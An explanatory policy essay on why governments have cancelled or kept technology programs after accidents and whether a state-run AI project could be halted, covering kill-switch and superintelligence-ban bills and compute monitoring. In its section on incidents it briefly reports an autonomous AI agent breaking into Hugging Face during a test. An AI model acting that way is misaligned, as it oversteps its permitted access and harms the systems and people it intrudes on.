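German opposition to nuclear power was much older than the Fukushima accident. Protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the Green party grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that would have closed the last reactor in the early 2020s. Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, despite strong public opposition. Sixteen days after the tsunami, the Greens won enough votes to lead a state government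 for the first time, in a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost 60 years.

Whether Fukushima counts as a trigger depends on which earlier plan is used for comparison. Under the 2010 extension, the last reactor would have run until about the mid-2030s, so the accident brought the end forward by more than a decade. But Germany closed its last reactors almost exactly when expected under the 2002 law. Without the accident, a later government might still have repealed the extension, but it would have had to win an election first. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the reversal.

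The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017) found that countries' responses ranged from faster phase-outs to further expansion. It notes that electricity prices, financing problems and competition from gas, coal and renewables also affected many of these decisions.

Some governments have since changed course. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 nuclear phase-out law. That August the Swiss government proposed lifting its post-Fukushima ban on new plants. In January 2026 the company that owns the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan, its first since the accident. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor two days after the Belgian vote. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called Germany's exit a serious mistake, but companies are already dismantling the plants, which makes a revival much harder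 than repealing a law.

### Monju

Japan's Monju reactor was a prototype breeder, like Clinch River, but Japan finished building it. In December 1995, less than four months after the reactor first supplied electricity, a thermometer housing broke off in a pipe. About 640 kilograms of liquid sodium leaked and burned. Nobody was hurt and no dangerous radiation escaped. The state corporation that ran Monju then released edited video of the damage and hid the rest, and this cover-up harmed its reputation more than the fire did.

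A thermometer housing is fairly easy to replace, but Monju's operator needed more than 14 years to win back permission to run the reactor. It restarted in May 2010. That August a three-ton piece of refueling equipment fell into the reactor vessel, and the plant never ran again. The new nuclear regulator Japan created after Fukushima found that the operator had failed to inspect about 10,000 parts. In 2015 the regulator told the government to find a different operator. The government could not find one, and in December 2016 it decided to close Monju. By then Japan had spent about ¥1 trillion on the reactor, which had run for only 250 days.

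The 1995 leak at the Monju reactor crippled the program, but the government did not cancel it until 21 years later. The regulator's loss of confidence in the operator was a much more direct trigger. The government had reasons to wait. Japan planned to recycle plutonium from used fuel, and Monju was supposed to show how to use the plutonium. The northern prefecture of Aomori had accepted used fuel on the understanding that it would be recycled, so giving up the plan could have forced the government to find another place for the fuel. When the government closed Monju, it promised to continue research on similar reactors.

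### Apollo and the Space Shuttle

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft during a test on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure, and the hatch opened inward, so the crew could not get out. At congressional hearings, senators criticized NASA for not disclosing earlier complaints about the contractor's work. But engineers could see what to change, and they built a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed flammable materials and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. Astronauts flew the redesigned spacecraft 21 months after the fire, and a later crew landed on the Moon in July 1969.

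The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas escaped through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, and Congress paid for a replacement. The program survived but lost much of its work. President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, and the Air Force moved its own to ordinary rockets and abandoned a shuttle launch site in California that had cost billions. NASA also cancelled a hydrogen-fueled rocket stage meant to fly inside the shuttle. Engineers had worried about that stage for years, so the accident probably triggered its cancellation.

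In February 2003 *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Less than a year later, President George W. Bush announced that the shuttles would retire in 2010, after finishing the International Space Station. The last shuttle flight landed in July 2011.

Shortly before the accident, NASA was planning to fly the shuttles until at least the mid-2010s and perhaps past 2020. The loss of *Columbia* therefore seems to have shortened the program by several years. Bush could not easily stop it sooner, because the station was half built and only the shuttle could carry its remaining large sections. Station crews could travel on Russian Soyuz capsules, which were their only transport for nine years after 2011.

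### The V-22 crashes of 2000

Two V-22 crashes in April and December 2000 killed 23 Marines as the aircraft was about to enter full production. Investigators were also examining claims that officers had pressed a squadron to falsify maintenance records. Dick Cheney, who had tried to end the program as defense secretary, was now vice president, and Sean O'Keefe was deputy budget director. The Los Angeles Times' *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey* reported that the deaths had made it increasingly hard for some legislators to support the aircraft openly.

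The V-22 program still had about 15,000 workers in 43 states, and the head of the Marine Corps denied that the service was working on a backup plan. In 2001 a Pentagon panel recommended building the aircraft slowly while engineers fixed it. In the first crash the aircraft had lost lift because it descended too fast, and in the second it had a hydraulic leak and a software fault. Engineers rerouted the hydraulic lines, corrected the software and gave pilots warnings and new limits on their rate of descent. The V-22 flew again in May 2002, and the Pentagon approved full production in 2005.

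### What separates the two groups

| Program | Substitute | Organized opposition | Program leaders killed | Did the fault look repairable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British airships | Ships; aeroplanes were improving | Little, apart from advocates of spending cuts | Yes | Yes, but the shortage of lift remained |
| German reactors | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | A mass movement and a party | No | German plants had no such fault |
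| Monju | Ordinary reactors | Residents and antinuclear groups | No | The leak did; the operator did not |
| Apollo | None in time for the 1969 goal | Some critics in Congress | No | Yes |
| Shuttle, 1986 | Ordinary rockets for satellites, none for US crews | Little | No | Yes |
| Shuttle, 2003 | Soyuz for crews, none for large station parts | Little | No | Only partly |
| V-22 | Old helicopters | Senior officials and auditors | No | Yes |

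A repairable fault helps a program survive an accident, but it can't be the main explanation for why some programs survive and others don't. Monju's thermometer was far easier to fix than the shuttle's foam, which broke off again on the first flight after *Columbia* and grounded the fleet for another year.

Opposition explains somewhat better why some programs ended after accidents and others survived. In Germany, opponents of nuclear power had spent decades preparing the case for closing reactors, and a phase-out schedule already existed when Fukushima gave them a majority. Nobody had a comparable plan for ending Apollo. But the V-22 survived despite determined opponents in high office, and the airship programs ended even though they faced little organized opposition.

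Whether a program survived an accident probably depended most on whether the government still had a commitment that only that machine could meet. The United States had promised to reach the Moon by the end of 1969 and later to finish a space station with foreign partners, and the Marines needed to replace worn-out helicopters. By contrast, Britain had no airship service that anyone depended on, and Japan could generate electricity without a breeder reactor.

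The effect of the deaths of a program's leaders is harder to judge, because R101 is the only example. Their deaths clearly weakened the British program, but also gave its supporters an emotional argument. Sir John Simon, who led the inquiry, urged Parliament to keep R100 partly because the dead men had believed in it.

### Studies of disasters and policy

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether disasters generally lead to reform by studying floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015, and checked whether scores rose more where disasters in the first period had been unusually frequent,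 deadly or costly for that country.

They found no such pattern. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after they allowed for income and the type of disaster. Chile and Japan had both suffered unusually heavy losses, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed. However, governments scored themselves, and adopting flood precautions is different from cancelling a reactor. The study is a good reason to doubt that large disasters usually produce large reforms, but it doesn't show how likely an accident is to end a program.

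Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports that the 1986 explosion in Soviet Ukraine slowed growth in the number of nuclear plants worldwide. Most of the effect came from longer construction delays in democracies, and it was larger in countries with plenty of coal, oil or gas. Qian sees this as evidence of lobbying by rival energy companies, though cheap local fuel would also have made it easier to do without new reactors. Another statistical study, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016), found that Chernobyl's effect on construction wore off in some regions after 10 to 30 years.

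Voters also reacted to Chernobyl. In *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, Mehic (2023) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of fallout. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, Mehic found that places with more fallout gave more votes to the Green party, which entered parliament in 1988. The shift in opinion came from people who followed local news closely.

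*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* compares 12 democracies over the two years after March 2011, using news reports, opinion surveys, legislation and editorials. It suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy when opponents of the existing policy mobilize intensely. Germany fits this pattern well, but the study drew the idea from these 12 countries and did not test it on others.

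## State computing and AI programs that governments have ended

Accidents played no part in ending the four state programs most similar to a state-run AI project. Britain cut its funding for AI research after a critical report in 1973, and Japan let a ten-year computer project expire in 1992. In the United States, a military program to build intelligent machines gradually ended between 1988 and 1993, and in 2003 Congress stopped another that was meant to search databases for terrorists. All four were small compared with reactor and rocket programs. The most expensive cost about $1 billion, half of what the United States spent on the Super Collider before canceling it.

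### The Lighthill report

In the 1960s Edinburgh became a center of British AI research under Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing's codebreakers during the war. The Science Research Council, which distributed government money for science, helped set up Michie's department with a large grant. By the early 1970s the council doubted the field was delivering what researchers had promised, according to Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*. Edinburgh and Sussex were also asking for expensive American computers. Howe (2007), who worked at Edinburgh at the time and later ran the department, adds in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the council had heard about bitter quarrels among Edinburgh's senior staff.

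The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work, at £12.60 a day. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill guidance before he began, so the report was less independent than it looked.

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or recognize speech. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was building robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw respectable but disappointing progress in A and C and even less in B. Without B, Lighthill argued, AI was hardly a single field, because automation belonged with engineering and brain models with biology.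 With this argument, the council could cut AI without rejecting all the research done under that name.

Michie wrote a long defense and asked for more money. But Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another of the department's founders, sided with Lighthill, so the council could cite one Edinburgh leader against the other.

Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and Howe describes a loss of confidence that lasted a decade. Neither gives a figure for the cut. In *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, by Sparck Jones and Lam, Lam defends Lighthill, arguing that nobody can test whether British AI would have thrived without his report. Lam also points out that American AI companies were in a slump by 1990 too. That makes it less likely that one report caused all of the field's troubles.

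Some of the work continued. In 1974 Edinburgh reorganized its AI groups into one department, with a separate unit for Michie. David Warren, a researcher in the new department, developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. By 1981 leading British researchers were ready to seek substantial funding again. They called their subject IKBS, for "intelligent knowledge-based systems", partly to avoid the stigma of the Lighthill report, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). The government included IKBS in the Alvey Programme, a national information technology program that began in 1983, and Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

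Britain cut back its AI research in 1973 and later revived it under a new name. The research was unusually easy to cut because Britain had no national AI program with its own budget and managers. The council could simply turn down the next grant applications.

### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology." The main history of the program is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before the work was finished. The official responsible feared that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

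The plan was to put better chips into computers with many processors working in parallel, which would run AI software that could see, understand speech and reason. The software would then go into three military systems: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Many in Congress saw the program as the American answer to Japan's Fifth Generation. DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the program, according to the agency's accounts.

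The budget cuts of 1986 and 1987 reduced the program's funding. Reagan had shielded the Strategic Defense Initiative from these cuts, so they fell more heavily on other military research. In late 1987, the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He compared the program to trying to row to the Moon. Schwartz thought that AI was possible in principle but needed new ideas, and that no amount of money could produce them on schedule.

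Schwartz reduced spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and ended work on the self-driving vehicle. He favored parallel computers, which were making faster progress. Robert Simpson, one of the AI managers, opposed the cuts with a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or in prototype. The list did not persuade Schwartz, but his superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

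Parts of the program with a military customer did better. The Army was enthusiastic about a battle-planning system, which is partly why Schwartz kept funding it. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. That claim is probably exaggerated, but it suggests how much one satisfied user can help a program's reputation.

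DARPA never announced that it had given up on machine intelligence. It published no annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988 and never released a plan for a second phase. When Fields testified on the agency's budget in March 1990, he did not mention the program by name. The work on parallel computers moved into a new program, High Performance Computing, which Senator Al Gore and several other agencies supported. Few people noticed when Strategic Computing formally ended on June 30, 1993.

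DARPA downsized the AI work and renamed the computer work. In the same year, Les Aspin loudly announced the end of Star Wars, though most of its work continued. DARPA instead abandoned its main goal without telling anyone. This spared the agency an argument with the program's backers, but it also meant that Congress never asked what the $1 billion had bought.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The machines would use many processors at once and run programs written as statements of logic. The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. It was also meant to raise Japan's prestige by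 refuting the charge that the country only exploited others' ideas, according to a report by Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist invited to evaluate the project.

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project produced working machines and some admired research. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised its use of logic to design hardware and software together and the large speed gains from parallel processing. The machines were designed for the main uses of computers in the 1990s, but by 1992 most customers were content with cheaper general-purpose computers.

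The ministry had planned for the project to last ten years. Shapiro describes a workshop in June 1992 where one logic-programming researcher after another praised the project in front of two ministry officials and urged them to extend the life of the institute that ran it. He called this "well-orchestrated psychological warfare". The researchers had little success. Some work continued past the tenth year, and Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, mentions a planned follow-on project, but the ministry did not start another ten-year program.

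The Fifth Generation project therefore expired after a short extension. Because it had a fixed end date, its supporters in Japan needed a new decision to continue it, and there was only weak evidence that ordinary companies wanted the machines. In the yearly American budget, by contrast, opponents usually have to find a majority to stop an established program. Ending the Japanese project was also easier because its engineers came from computer manufacturers, and many could return to them.

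### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, DARPA began developing software to search for signs of terrorist plots in government and private records, including travel, medical and credit card data. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra scandal, ran the office in charge. Total Information Awareness (TIA), the system meant to combine the software, had a budget of $10 million for fiscal 2003 and a planned $20 million for 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, put the total for 2001 to 2003 at $245 million. The figures differ mainly because people disagreed about which of the office's projects belonged to TIA.

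A public outcry began in late 2002, and early the next year Congress demanded a detailed report. DARPA delivered it in May 2003, having changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name (*Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003)). That September, House and Senate negotiators still accepted a Senate proposal to remove the program's funding, and they ordered Poindexter's office to close immediately.

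The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), in the Congressional Record, shows that the negotiators had considered that the program might be renamed. They barred money for it under either name, for its components and for "any successor program". DARPA could keep only four of the office's research projects, which dealt with disease outbreaks, war games and translation. The ban exempted counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex, but agencies could use them only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

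Intelligence agencies took over some of the work of Total Information Awareness (TIA). *TIA lives on*, an article based partly on unnamed sources, reports that two of the most important components moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. One was the prototype that connected the other tools, for which DARPA had awarded a $19 million contract in 2002. The prototype had included software to protect privacy, which the new managers may have dropped or cut back. If so, cancelling the program over privacy concerns left the surviving part with weaker privacy protection.

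Sniffen (2004) reported for the Associated Press that Congress also left alone a similar $64 million program at the same research office, which employed some of the same researchers. Secrecy News (2003) noted that one such program had little publicity and no figure like Poindexter for opponents to rally against.

Congress ended TIA at DARPA, but parts of it continued elsewhere under new names. Judged by the checks used earlier for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the cancellation closed the office and narrowed the legal authority, but much of the technical work and the purpose continued. DARPA had always intended to hand successful prototypes to intelligence and law enforcement agencies, so some of those agencies were ready to take over when Congress ended DARPA's role.

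### What the four endings have in common

| Program | Who ended it | Kind of ending | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI research, cut from 1973 | The council that funded it | Downsizing, then revival | A smaller department at Edinburgh; work on automation and brain models |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | DARPA's own managers | Downsizing and renaming | Parallel computers; some AI research |
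| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | The ministry, by not renewing it | Expiry | A short follow-on project |
| Total Information Awareness, ended 2003 | Congress | Cancellation, with parts renamed | Data-mining tools in intelligence agencies |

Only TIA comes close to a full cancellation, and its technology was also what other agencies most clearly wanted. The other three delivered much less than had been promised. Few people outside the laboratories depended on them, so their sponsors could move the money elsewhere without taking a working tool away from anyone. In Britain and at DARPA, influential computer scientists also agreed that too much had been promised.

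Each of these programs had some success. Strategic Computing's work on speech recognition, for example, met or exceeded its 1983 goals, and researchers found commercial partners to continue some of it. The sponsors mainly gave up on the larger goal of general machine intelligence.

These precedents are therefore good evidence that states will abandon AI when it doesn't work as well as they hoped, but they include no case of a state stopping AI that worked. The closest is TIA, which ended over civil liberties, but it was still a prototype and Congress allowed agencies to keep using some of its tools abroad. The lack of a case doesn't prove that states would refuse to stop useful AI, because until recently little AI was valuable enough to test this. Governments have given up other technologies that worked, including intermediate-range missiles and American biological weapons.

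The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 is closer to the present situation. It involved AI that was already in use, but the Pentagon only changed suppliers.

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying that its predecessor had promised them without setting aside the money. They included an £800 million supercomputer at Edinburgh and £500 million for computers for AI research. The Edinburgh machine was not yet running, so no users lost access. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh. That revival took ten months, compared with about ten years after the Lighthill report.

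## Whether a state-run AI project could be halted

Unlike the programs that Britain, Japan and DARPA gave up, a state-run AI project would probably already work by the time anyone tried to stop it. No government has disclosed a project that fits the definition used here, so evidence on whether one could be halted has to come from past programs to build reactors, rockets and weapons.

### Who builds the most capable AI now

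In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the leading models with private money, and the federal government is a customer. In June 2026 President Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and form deeper partnerships with the companies, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). China's strongest models also come from companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, although the Chinese state supports the industry and has more ways to pressure it. Abu Dhabi's government comes closer to running its own project. Its Technology Innovation Institute built the Falcon models, but they are not among the world's best.

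The closest American effort to a state-run AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of a platform combining government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. But the purpose is to apply AI to problems such as nuclear fusion and new materials, and the order does not call for building the most capable AI possible.

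The order committed no money, as AIP noted, and most of the early funding came from the Energy Department's annual appropriations, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Genesis still gained backers quickly. By July 2026, it involved more than 15 agencies and over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The program's consortium included all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 outside organizations (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The partners had promised more than $800 million in support, including computing time and access to AI models.

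The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026, to coordinate federal policy, and despite its name, it doesn't build AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It is commissioning a report on AI risks and setting up a system for companies to report incidents, but members discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton may let the industry set up its own standards body (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

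### Proposals for a national project

Some writers expect the government to take over development of the most capable AI, and think it should. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably with the companies as partners or contractors. He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, that such powerful technology belonged under a public chain of command, and that a large lead over China would let the country slow down when the work became dangerous.

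In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that equals or surpasses people at all mental tasks. It also wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies. Such contracts would make the project's funding steadier but its cancellation more expensive.

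Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected the Manhattan Project as a model in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected China to see such a project as a bid for permanent superiority and to respond with sabotage, by hacking or even attacking data centers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), worried more about the power such a project would give the few people in charge.

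*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should prepare to halt AI, whoever builds it, so that they have the option if they later decide they need it. The paper examines how governments could lose that option, but it does not call for an immediate halt. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

### The argument from past cancellations

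The case for thinking that a government could halt its own AI project has three premises:

1. Governments have cancelled programs with strong backers.
2. They did so when someone with the power to stop the program wanted to, its backers were divided or outvoted, and its purpose had faded or a substitute existed.
3. A state-run AI project could come to meet these conditions.

The first premise is secure. The Super Collider, for example, still had majority support in the Senate when Congress cancelled it. The second premise fits most of the cases fairly well, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Nobody had found the Higgs boson by 1993, so the collider's scientific purpose was as good as it had been in 1987, but members of Congress had become less willing to pay for it.

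Programs can also outlive their purpose. The N1 continued for almost five years after Apollo 11 landed. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered because the war with Japan was not over. So the conditions in the second premise make a cancellation possible but not certain.

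The third premise is the hardest to defend, because AI differs from most of the cancelled programs in ways that could protect it.

### An AI project that pays for itself

Clinch River and the Super Collider would have produced nothing usable until they were finished, so Congress could stop them without taking anything away from users. An AI project would produce usable models along the way. Agencies, and perhaps paying customers, would come to depend on one model while the developers worked on the next.

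If a state-run AI project cost $50 billion a year and its models brought in $60 billion, ending it would add $10 billion a year to the deficit. Conservatives and liberals joined to end the Clinch River reactor and the Superconducting Super Collider mainly to save money, which ending this project would not do.

But the government could keep the existing models running and stop only the development of new ones. If development accounts for $30 billion of the $50 billion, this would save $30 billion a year until competitors released better models and customers left. Barnett favors this kind of halt, partly because it would be less painful. It would work only if the existing models were safe to keep using.

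### Rivals and private money

A foreign rival could give the project a lasting purpose. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Soviet Union's collapse removed one argument for the collider, but few people expect Chinese AI companies to disappear. A president who stopped an American project while China continued would be accused of surrendering.

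Governments have given up weapons while a rival still existed, as Reagan and Gorbachev did with intermediate-range missiles, but each side could count and inspect what the other destroyed. Rivalry would also matter less if leaders believed that nobody could control the finished system, because being first to build it would then be no advantage. They would have to believe this before either country had built one, when the evidence would still be open to dispute.

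Private money would also protect a state AI project, because developers who used technology companies' computers and investors' money might carry on without the state if Congress cut the project's funding. Congress could end Clinch River by withholding funds because industry would not pay for the reactor itself. But large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2025, many times what the government has committed to Genesis. This protection would last only while investors expected a profit, and they can leave much faster than Congress can act.

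### Moving faster than the budget

Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by 3 to 60 times each year. Over the 18 months or so that a federal budget takes to prepare, the reduction would be between about fivefold and more than 450-fold. Legislators could therefore vote on a project very different from the one they examined in hearings.

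The speed of AI development mainly weakens the yearly appropriation as a way to stop a project, because Congress can pass a separate law faster than a budget and a president can act in a day. Congress used appropriations to end both Clinch River and the Superconducting Super Collider. Secrecy would weaken this method further by leaving the decision to a few cleared legislators and officials, although such officials did end the Manned Orbiting Laboratory.

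### What would make a halt easier

A government would also have some practical advantages in halting a state project. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, so a president could have the power cut at a small number of sites. The government could also end its contracts for convenience. If a single agency ran the project, the president would have to give the order to only one organization, rather than to several competing companies, each with its own board and investors.

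A single chain of command makes a project easier to halt only if the person at the top wants to halt it. If the president supports the project, Congress has to overcome both the president and the project's backers, and most of the people who understand the technology may work for the project. Congress could also protect the project from a president who wants to end it, as it protected the V-22 from Cheney. A project that Congress had written into law would be harder for a president to end than one based on an executive order, as Lewis found for federal agencies.

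The backers are already unusually divided. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also called for more government oversight. Disagreement among physicists hurt the Super Collider, and open disagreement among AI researchers could also hurt a national AI project. However, people who think the work is too dangerous would probably refuse to join, so the project's staff might be more united than the field.

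### Incidents as triggers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Four months later the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

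Public concern about AI is more common than legislation. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Polls like this don't measure how many people would vote on the issue or give up an AI tool they used at work.

Accidents ended past programs mainly when the government could do without the technology. If officials depended on an AI project, they would probably treat a misbehaving agent as a fault to fix, as NASA did after the Apollo fire. The public might not even hear of an incident inside a classified laboratory. The reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is building should warn the government early about breaches and hacks, but warnings that only officials see would give the project's opponents little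 to use against it.

### Stopping the project without stopping the technology

When Congress ended the Super Collider, nobody else in the United States could afford to build one, but staff from a cancelled AI project could take much of what they had learned to a company or another country. The government might find it easiest to close its project when a company sold a model nearly as good. The company's model would satisfy the second premise by providing a substitute, but closing the state project would do little to stop the technology.

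The model, a set of numbers called weights, is also easy to copy. Barnett puts the size of the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training normally produces many copies on different machines. Even if a government deleted all of them, it would have no reliable way to prove this to another country.

*The Closing Window* proposes acting before a dangerous model exists. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a government can police training far more easily than use.

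The paper lists 15 developments that would make a halt harder and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training; new kinds of AI; the creation of a dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; untracked chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
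| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

More efficient training would gradually undermine the plan. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If that number fell threefold a year and the training time stayed the same, it would take about 400 chips in five years. If it fell sixtyfold a year, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. The paper gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows how capable or widespread AI has to become before a halt is impossible.

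The ratings are informed guesses, and a few seem oversimplified. For example, Barnett treats company influence as reversible, but companies could use that influence to spread chips and models that governments could not recover.

A state-run project could keep its chips and model weights in a few guarded places, which would make copying less likely. But it might also create a dangerous model sooner, and other countries would want proof that it had stopped. Barnett points out that governments unwilling to open military data centers to inspectors may also refuse to open secret AI programs. A government might struggle to hide such a program completely, though, because few researchers can advance the most capable AI and others would notice if many of them disappeared from public work.

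### The bills of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran's bill, would require companies to remain able to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that an operator offers to others, with at least $500 million in revenue the year before.

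The bill would probably not reach a government laboratory that kept its model for official use. Even if it did, the homeland security secretary, who works for the president, would be unlikely to shut down a project the president wanted. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that came just before it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January 2027.

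The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

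The ban applies to any "person or entity". In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court presumed that "person" in a federal law does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. "Entity" may be broader, but if Congress wanted to stop a state-run project, it would be wise to name federal agencies explicitly. The ban would be easier to enforce against the project's contractors, which are plainly private entities.

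The new department would also supervise the destruction of any banned system, which would be difficult if nobody could confirm that all the copies were gone. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on one.

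Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January, but Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto the bill.

### Choices that would keep a halt possible

A government can make an AI project easier to stop later by setting an expiry date, requiring outside review, releasing money in stages, and naming someone with the authority to end the work. The best time to do this is before the project has many contractors and users.

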